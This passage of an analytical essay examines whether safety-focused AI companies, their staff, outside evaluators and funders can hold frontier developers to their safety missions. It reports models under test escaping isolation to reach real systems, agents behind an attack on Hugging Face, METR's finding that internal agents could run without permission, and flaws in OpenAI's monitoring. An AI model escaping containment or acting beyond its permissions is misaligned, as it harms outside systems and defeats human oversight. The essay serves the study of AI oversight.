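Among the releases, Anthropic's decision about Mythos is the strongest evidence that mission affected behaviour. The company's own tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. No outsider had yet shown that it was dangerous, and Anthropic could have said less and sold more. Instead, it gave access to selected partners, and in June it offered everyone a model of the same class with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told NPR that the founders and the trust had agreed on the delay, but when they felt they were ahead. In the racing model, a leader can be safer than a follower, so the Mythos decision does not show what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

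Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is different because the government opposed the company's restrictions. In February, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Negotiations collapsed, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. Fear of the government cannot explain that refusal. A wish to please staff and some customers may have played a part, but the decision seems hard to account for without conviction. However, it concerned how customers may use a model, and a company could hold firm on that while cutting corners on its own testing.

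Anthropic also says in its prospectus that it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could direct computing power to its research and safety priorities. This is weak evidence of a sacrifice for safety, because a company without enough chips to meet demand has to give something up, and "research" can include making models more powerful.

### Do systematic comparisons favour the mission-driven companies?

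Individual decisions can be picked to favour any company, so several groups have compared developers on a fixed list of questions. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the American government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

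The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may have done nothing or may not have disclosed what it did. The eight promises also did not include OpenAI's promise to give its alignment team chips, so OpenAI could lead this ranking and still break that promise.

Two other ratings cover all five developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) has a panel of outside experts grade each company in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well a company's written policies identify, measure and control risks. TIME reported SaferAI's scores in *Top AI Firms Fall Short on Safety, New Studies Find* (2025).

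| | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both lists, as the theory predicts. Their lead over Google is small in the first and large in the second, and Meta and Google swap places between the two, so the choice of method matters. No company did well, and none scored above a D in the part of the Future of Life Institute's index that covers plans for preventing a catastrophe. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it might grade harshly, but that would not obviously favour one developer over another. Both ratings came before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

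Both methods reward companies for writing things down, which favours those that want to look safe, whether or not they test their models carefully. The two kinds of company differ less clearly in how promptly they publish. TechCrunch reported in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and Google replied that the release was experimental. A few weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model, according to *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Each company had left a term open to interpretation and chose the reading that let it release its model. xAI missed its own deadline for a finished safety policy, as TechCrunch noted in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025).

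Five companies are too few to separate the effect of a mission from the effects of size, customers or leadership. Google is also an imperfect example of an ordinary company, because its AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent years seeking a legal structure that would limit Google's control over powerful AI. *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) reported that Google had ended the talks. If Google's rating in the Future of Life Institute's index is closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's, one possible reason is that an ordinary company can employ many people who care about safety.

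## Can safety staff hold their company to its mission?

An AI company's safety staff know things its trustees and regulators may never learn, such as which tests a manager cut short. They usually have no right to stop a release, but they can refuse to do the work, leave, or tell outsiders what they know. If managers believe staff would do any of these, the threat alone may keep the company to its mission.

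### When would managers believe the threat?

A refusal works when the company cannot easily give the task to someone else. In 2018 a group of Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed for sensitive military contracts. About 4,000 employees also signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its Maven contract lapse. A lone tester who refuses to approve a model has much less leverage, because her manager can ask a colleague to approve it. She would have more if the company's published rules required her signature, or if her colleagues had agreed to refuse as well.

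A safety employee's threat to leave is believable if she has another job to go to and would give up little by taking it. Her threat to tell outsiders is believable if she has evidence they can check, and if the law or her savings would protect her afterwards. The outsiders must also be able to do something about the problem.

Managers then have to compare the damage with what the company would lose by giving in. Suppose that releasing a model now is worth 10 more to a company than waiting, and that the company loses 3 when an engineer who trains models leaves and 1 when a safety tester leaves. Four engineers who threatened to leave together could make the company wait, but it would take more than ten testers. Safety staff therefore need allies among the people who build the product.

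### Who would take her place?

A researcher who cares about safety also has to consider what happens to the work after she leaves. Francois's *Making a Difference* models people who care about a result no matter who produces it. In Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model, by contrast, a worker gets satisfaction only from a project she works on herself, so she doesn't care who would otherwise have done the job.

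Suppose a safety researcher values careful testing at 100 and could earn 30 more elsewhere. If her company could enforce careful work, any successor would have to do it too, so she would have no safety reason to turn down the higher pay. If it cannot, her choice depends on how likely her successor is to be equally committed. If that chance is 80%, staying is worth only 20 to her, so she leaves. If it is 50%, staying is worth 50, so she stays.

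In Francois's example, most academics would rather do research than run their university department, but they will volunteer if a self-interested colleague might otherwise get the job. He finds that this motive can persist even with many possible volunteers.

His model is about taking a badly paid job, but the same reasoning should apply to leaving one. It implies that the most committed safety staff may be the least able to pressure their employer by threatening to leave. A tester who expects a careless successor will hesitate to leave because safety would suffer, and her managers know this. If she expects a good successor, she can leave without worrying about safety, but the company loses little. An engineer who makes models more powerful doesn't face this dilemma, because her departure hurts the company without weakening its testing.

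### How many committed staff does a company need?

A company might also keep its mission because dropping it would demoralise the workforce. Ghatak summarises his 2025 model with Besley and Linchuan Xu, in which a company keeps its mission for this reason only if the share of motivated workers starts above a threshold. *The Evolution of Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2023) sets out a very similar model in full.

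The firm in these models cares only about profit. Adopting a mission costs it something, but motivated workers then work harder for a smaller bonus. Suppose each worker has one task, worth 1 to the firm if she does it. The task's unpleasantness varies evenly between 0 and 1, and she does it if her reward exceeds its unpleasantness. Without a mission, the most profitable bonus is 0.5, so workers do half the tasks and the firm earns 0.25 per worker. A mission costs the firm 0.11 per worker and gives each motivated worker an extra 0.4 in satisfaction from doing the task.

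| Share of workers who are motivated | Best bonus with the mission | Profit per worker with the mission | Profit per worker without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The threshold here is 50%. Above it, the firm keeps the mission, motivated workers earn more in bonuses than selfish ones because they do more tasks, and newcomers tend to copy them. Below it, the firm drops the mission and the motivated workers gradually disappear. If μ is the share of motivated workers, then next year's share is

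μ + ρμ(1 − μ)(2G − 1)

where ρ is the fraction of staff the firm replaces each year. G is the chance that a newcomer with a motivated mentor takes after that mentor. It is above one half when the firm has a mission and below one half when it doesn't, so the share heads towards either 100% or zero.

A founder who is willing to lose money can keep the mission going until enough workers share it, after which even a selfish successor would keep it. Besley and Ghatak's example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose ethical stance had apparently survived its takeover by Unilever. The example is much less convincing now, because Jerry Greenfield, one of the founders, resigned in 2025 and accused Unilever of silencing the brand.

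The model can't directly show how very fast hiring affects the share, because it keeps the firm the same size. Replacing staff faster (a higher ρ) only speeds up any change already under way. Even if the firm grew, hiring would not dilute a share above the threshold, because every newcomer in the model gets a mentor and learns at once.

Real mentors have limited time. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, 80 of them motivated. Each motivated worker can mentor one newcomer a year, and half of the newcomers who get a mentor become motivated. If the firm hires 200 people in one year, only 80 get a mentor and 40 become motivated, so the motivated share of the workforce falls to 40%, below the threshold. If it hires 50 a year for four years, everyone gets a mentor and the share falls only to 60%.

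Anthropic has grown from seven founders to 5,300 employees in about six years. If a company doubles its staff every year, at least half of its employees are always in their first year. This need not weaken the company's commitment to its mission if most recruits already care about safety, which is more likely at a company famous for it. But people who join after the company becomes rich may have different motives from those who joined before.

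The model also suggests a limit to what committed staff can achieve. In the example, the firm would drop a mission that cost more than 0.24 per worker, even if every worker were motivated. Holding back an important AI model could be far more expensive than sourcing ice cream ethically. A delay that cost Anthropic $5 billion would come to nearly $1 million per employee. To cover that cost, the mission would have to make employees worth that much more to the company, on average.

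### The week OpenAI's staff defeated its board

Staff have shown their power most clearly so far by opposing a board that said it was protecting the mission. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, promised jobs to all the employees. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

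The staff's threat to leave OpenAI was unusually believable. They could move to Microsoft together, and without them OpenAI would have had almost nobody to run or improve its models. They also didn't have to worry that their replacements would do the work worse, since they expected to continue it themselves at Microsoft.

Their motives are harder to establish. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests a financial motive. It describes employees with large shareholdings as "superstakeholders", who want profits as much as any investor but can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI staff had been expecting to sell some of their shares. After the dismissal, outside investors began to withdraw from such sales and considered valuing the shares at zero. The sale eventually closed in February 2024, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, compared with $29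 billion a year earlier. The chapter acknowledges that its account of the week is speculation.

Employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman. Many had joined the company while he led it, and they may have thought he was the best person to carry out its mission. If so, they were enforcing the mission as they understood it, and they disagreed with the board about what it required.

Staff also had reasons to distrust the board, whatever they thought of Altman. The board had accused him of not being consistently candid but gave staff almost no details, and their letter called the directors incapable of overseeing the company. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter, which is hard to explain by loyalty alone.

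If money was the main motive, employees with valuable shares should have been more likely to sign than recent recruits with few. But over 90% signed, which leaves little difference between the groups to compare, and some may have signed because their colleagues could see who had not. All three motives probably played a part. The financial one deserves particular attention because it would be present in any similar dispute, whereas a board could avoid much of the distrust by explaining its decision.

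### The price of leaving OpenAI

The safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 had much less effect. Jan Leike, who co-led the alignment team, wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products, but OpenAI carried on without the team. This fits the earlier example, in which losing several testers harms the company less than a delay would.

Departing OpenAI staff did win one dispute, over their right to criticise the company. OpenAI had asked people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to do so, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms.

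Such terms make staff a weaker check on the company even if it never takes back any shares. Outsiders learn little from a former employee's silence, because they cannot tell whether she saw nothing wrong or wanted to keep her shares. The staff who have been there longest are the most likely to know about a problem, and they also have the most shares to lose.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. The Hill reported that six of the 13 signed anonymously.

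### A letter that threatened nobody

Two years later, a much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026 that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. At launch, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day the number had reached 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

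The signatures are good evidence that concern about the speed of AI development is common inside these companies, but little evidence of whether staff would oppose their employers, because an employee risks very little by signing something her chief executive has signed. Dario Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, whom Fortune (2026) lists among the senior executives who supported it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

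The signatories also asked nothing of any single company. They accepted that no company could risk slowing down alone, as in the racing model, where every team would be safer if all of them slowed. A promise by engineers at all four companies to stop work if their employers trained a model without agreed safeguards would have been a real threat. It would also have addressed the fear of a reckless rival, because the rival's engineers would have stopped too.

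### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his shares would have vested, or become his to keep, after six months.

Coxon pointed out that giving up shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. It is good evidence that he was sincere, though he still held shares in OpenAI and so still had a financial interest in the industry. It is weaker evidence that he was right. Someone who leaves after four months loses less than someone with years of shares at stake, and has had less time to learn how the company behaves.

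Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to corner-cutting later. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. A high level of enmity has the same effect in the racing model. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate for the pressure they were under.

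Two current employees publicly supported some of his claims, according to Fortune (2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It is encouraging that a senior employee could write this and keep his job. But Anthropic itself warns of existential risks in its prospectus, so he was mostly repeating the company's view in stronger terms. Anthropic's response to an employee who revealed that a particular test had been careless would better show how much criticism it tolerates.

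### What $232 billion does to the cost of speaking out

NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion of its shares when the company went public. That averages about $44 million per employee. If the total includes the seven founders, whose stakes were worth over $20 billion each, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones.

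This wealth makes it easier to leave. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so someone with $20 million in shares could take out $2 million before tax, enough for most people to support themselves after losing a job. The listing also makes it harder to keep former staff quiet by restricting their share sales. A private company can decide who may sell its shares and when, but the owner of freely tradable shares in a public company doesn't need its permission.

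The shares she keeps have the opposite effect. If her warning delayed a release and the price fell by 5%, she would lose $900,000 on her remaining $18 million, and her colleagues would together lose billions. Even if she accepted her own loss, she might dread causing theirs. Any unvested shares would give her another reason to stay quiet until they vested.

This is a greater problem for collective threats than for individual ones. One rich and determined person can speak out, but forcing a company to delay a model may take hundreds of engineers, most of whom would be acting against their own financial interest. The same interest could lead them to side with the founders against the trust, as Tallarita fears.

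*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. It recognises that safety is hard to measure and that some harms would appear long after a typical three-year award had paid out. Such pay could also encourage staff to hide accidents, since reporting one would cost them and their colleagues money.

### What the law protects

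American law gives limited protection to AI staff who report dangers. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but Sayidali and colleagues explain that private-sector workers are generally protected only if they report a particular kind of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government might not have been protected, because a dangerous test is not necessarily illegal.

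According to Sayidali and colleagues, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, protects a safety warning only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who notices a badly isolated test may not know whether it could cause that much harm. The protection also may not last, because a proposal in Congress would replace state safety laws for frontier models with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

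The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

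Anthropic's stock market listing gives its staff some extra protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. The Act would cover a tester who reported that the company had lied to investors about its safety work, but not one who reported only that an honestly described test was too weak.

In the EU, poor testing of an AI model can itself break the law, which it often doesn't in America. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has protected workers who report breaches of the act. But the duty is general, so an employee may struggle to judge whether limited testing breaches it. The directive covers disclosures to the press only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to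 act or the danger is imminent. Many of the researchers who build these models work in California or London, and it is unclear how far the directive would help them.

Retaliation can be hard to prove even when the law forbids it. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The European directive addresses this problem by requiring an employer that punishes someone for whom a protected report is on record to prove that it had a legitimate reason. A rule like this would not compensate the executive for a fall in the value of her shares.

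## Can outside evaluators and grant-funded groups be relied on for safety work?

People who work for an outside evaluator normally own no shares in the company they examine, and its managers cannot dismiss them, so they risk less by reporting bad news than the company's own staff do. But they see only what the company shows them, and a developer that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate with the next. The funders of grant-funded groups, by contrast, usually want the truth but often cannot tell how good the research is.

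### Who pays the evaluators?

METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It is funded mainly by donations, including from the UK's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. But it accepts substantial free access to the companies' models, so a developer could make its work more expensive by withdrawing that access.

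Refusing AI companies' money makes it harder for evaluators to hire. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, the founder of METR, explains that it has to compete with AI companies for staff. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is a lot for a research nonprofit, but roughly what two to four average Anthropic employees held in shares when the company listed. People who turn down such wealth to work at METR probably care about its mission, but there may not be many of them.

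Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, charges clients a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any payment that depends on the result, and any grant or investment from a developer it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of that developer. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee still wants its clients to hire it again.

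The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers fund it and civil service rules govern its staff's outside interests. It doesn't need developers as customers, but it does need them to give it access to their models. Anthropic had worked with the institute before, but in September 2026 it declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

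Commercial evaluators depend on developers for both money and access. Irregular, a security company backed by venture capital, sells hacking tests to developers. Accenture, a consultancy, uses its AI business, Faculty, to evaluate Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning about outside work supports this view, because Accenture could lose more by upsetting a business partner than by writing a weak report.

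A developer can also buy a stake in a commercial evaluator. The US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator in February 2025, and in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the company promised developers of all sizes an efficient route to voluntary testing. Four months later Meta, itself a developer, bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive.

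Nonprofit status does not rule out conflicts of interest. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, admitted in January 2025 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the funding until about the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test.

### Working with a company that can refuse

METR once had no formal arrangements with developers for testing new models, as it acknowledged in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. By early 2026 it had enough access to attempt an assessment of the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it their most capable internal model, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale,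 but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the published report, though some earlier agreements had given them one. But METR let any company withdraw silently until the company had approved the use of its information. Readers who see four participants therefore cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew because it disliked the findings. The companies could also remove non-public details, and METR disclosed removals only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with developers affected which removals it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

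METR deserves credit for admitting this, and its account shows why caring about the mission does not solve the problem. Suppose publishing a harsh finding does 1 unit of good now but carries a 10% chance of ending access that would do 20 units of good later. The expected loss is 2 units, which is more than the 1 unit gained, so an evaluator that cares only about safety should stay quiet. An evaluator that cares only about fees makes the same calculation in money.

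Outsiders may not be able to see how far such calculations went. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover the group's funding and its relationships with AI companies as well as the companies' technical secrets.

### When models under test reached real systems

Testing a model sometimes causes harm. In 2026 Meta and Google disclosed that models being tested at Irregular had reached real systems outside the test. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models also began as tests.

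The profit motive may have contributed to the accidents at Irregular, since a company on a fixed price could save money by checking a test's isolation less carefully, much as ESMOR saved on guards. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety missions, and tests of their models failed too. A fair comparison would require knowing how many similar tests each kind of organisation ran. Irregular specialises in hacking tests, so it would have more of these accidents than a biology evaluator even if it were equally careful.

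Unclear responsibility could explain some failures in outsourced tests. The developer knows how capable its model is, and the evaluator knows how it built the test environment, so each can assume that the other has checked whether this model could escape this environment. A contract that only requires isolation does not assign that check to either of them. This explanation works less well when one company runs the test itself, although two of its teams could make the same mistake.

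Lack of skill is consistent with more of the cases. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep its agents contained, yet it was slow to trace the attack to them. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) have a low opinion of the state of the field. Anka Reuel of Stanford University thinks people do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems grow more complex. METR also had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

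Moving hacking tests from companies to nonprofits would probably not prevent the next accident. It would help more to make one person responsible for isolating each test, and to have a second team try to find a way out before the test begins.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Payment has a clearer effect on whether an evaluator reports what it finds. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that had long required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose a customer.

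Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two roughly equal groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, and independent technicians repeated a sample of the readings. In the second year of the two-year experiment, auditors in this group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

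Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which honest readings would not have done. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most.

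Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This matters for the choice between selecting motivated evaluators and changing how they are paid, because the new incentives made ordinary commercial auditors much more honest, regardless of how much they cared about clean air. But the experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it does not show how much random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus each contributed.

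The model in *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) suggests that the repeat checks matter a great deal. In it, a government licenses private regulators to oversee AI companies, and each regulator chooses whether to do its job carefully or carelessly. The companies see that choice before they decide how safe to be.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can lead them to be careless. Suppose careful work costs a regulator 1 and makes every company behave. A careful regulator then has nobody to catch, so it earns no bounty and loses 1. A careless regulator would also earn no bounty, because it isn't looking, but it would avoid that loss. All the regulators therefore choose to be careless, and the companies learn that they can be careless too.

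Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. Suppose the payment is 2, and the government discovers a fraction v of the missed cases. (These numbers are illustrative.) A careful regulator earns 2 − 1 = 1, and a careless one earns 2(1 − v) on average. Careful work pays better if

v > 1/2

With a payment of 10, the government needs to discover only one missed case in ten, because a careless regulator has more to lose. But Bova and colleagues warn against paying too much, because regulators may then slow down companies that pose little risk.

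Current practice in AI resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the new one. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. METR refuses fees, so it has one less reason to please the company it reviews, but the company still decides whether to invite it back.

Copying the Gujarat system would be harder in AI for two reasons. First, no agreed limit separates a safe AI test result from a dangerous one. A second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of the model, much as the technicians in Gujarat could repeat a measurement with the same kind of instrument, but the technicians also had a legal limit to compare it with. Second, random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)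 describes the field as a handful of small groups. With only three or four able to do a given test, each would soon be assigned to the same developer again.

### Why funders write loose grants

An AI developer may not want to hear what an evaluator finds, but philanthropists who fund alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) usually want to know the results. But neither the funder nor the researcher knows in advance which experiments will be worth doing. A grant that lists twelve experiments commits the researcher to the last eleven even if the first shows that the idea is wrong.

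Funders therefore tend to choose people and broad topics and leave the details open. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research formerly called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals in 21 research areas in 2025. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave the reasoning in *Hits-based Giving* (2016), which argues that a philanthropist should sometimes support work that is more than 90% likely to fail, because a few large successes can make up for the rest.

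Some evidence from biology supports this approach. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute funds people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations, but also more papers that flopped, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks. But the institute picked its scientists, so some of the difference may come from its ability to spot talent.

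How does a funder know whether a loose grant worked? Results alone are slow to reveal it. Suppose a diligent group has a 30% chance of an important result from each grant, and a group that coasts has a 10% chance. A funder who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then sees three grants fail, should still put the chance that the group is diligent at

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.9³) = 32%

A funder could see a group fail on three grants over six years and still be unsure how good its work is. So funders also ask other researchers to judge the work, and they look at what the group tried and why it stopped. The group's main incentive is the prospect of having its grant renewed. Renewal rewards good work only if the funder's advisers can recognise it. Otherwise, it rewards whatever impresses them.

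Funders' independence also matters, because a group that depends on a single funder has a reason to agree with that funder. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies much of Coefficient Giving's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. A grantee that wanted to criticise Anthropic might worry about his investment even if the funder never objected.

### Should safety groups sell their work?

Some safety groups have concluded that grants cannot pay for enough work. Apollo Research began under the umbrella of a nonprofit and became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. It explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that it would find this demand hard to meet as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, favours what he calls AGI safety products, which are tools that companies buy to make advanced AI agents safer. Apollo's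 first is software that monitors agents that write code.

The argument is strongest for tools like this one. A company whose coding agent deletes its files suffers the harm itself, so it will pay for a tool that prevents this, and it can see whether the tool works. The same tool might later help catch an agent that is deliberately working against its developer. If so, customers would be funding research that now depends on donors.

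The danger is that customers' needs will decide what the group studies, and customers have little reason to pay for protection against harms that fall on other people. Partly for this reason, METR takes the opposite position to Apollo and regards independent funding as crucial to pursuing the most promising research. Apollo has tried to limit the danger by keeping its product team separate and by using philanthropic money for its governance work and part of its research.

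Selling products also creates a new conflict of interest. Apollo wants to sell its tools to frontier AI companies, some of which it also evaluates. The rules it published in 2025 forbid grants and investments from developers it evaluates, but do not mention selling products to those developers.

Apollo reserves two board seats, the third and the sixth, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the first of these seats. The board had only three seats at the time of the change, so the other two directors could outvote him. Luthien, another safety group that became a public benefit corporation, has a weaker version of this protection. Its charter lets an outside guardian appoint a director, but the company has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. Its founders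 also hold shares with seven times the normal votes.

A nonprofit that turns into a company raises Glaeser and Shleifer's worry about founders who convert and keep the money. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property and paid the appraised price. It had also warned donors since 2023 that it might convert. This is much better than a quiet transfer, although a young research group's ideas are hard to value.

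Investors can complicate an evaluator's position in less obvious ways. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, now assesses OpenAI's training. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. That investment should make Goodfire less inclined to flatter OpenAI, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to share less information with Goodfire.

### Evaluators inside the company

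In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Testing a finished model can miss problems that arise during its development. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which appeared much earlier. (Apollo now sells evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in the argument.)

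The new arrangements differ most in what the company can keep out of the evaluator's report.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the company can withhold from the public | Can the evaluator disclose the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anything, since it needs approval to publish | Only with approval |
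| METR at Anthropic, from October | Narrowly defined details | Yes |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Confidential details, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Yes |

Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the July pilot. OpenAI received a full 61-page report and later told the evaluators that it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but they did not verify this.

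Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Reuters reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic's equipment, desks in its offices, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has more limited access while it reviews one chapter of a risk report, and Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights later.

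In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. These groups get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

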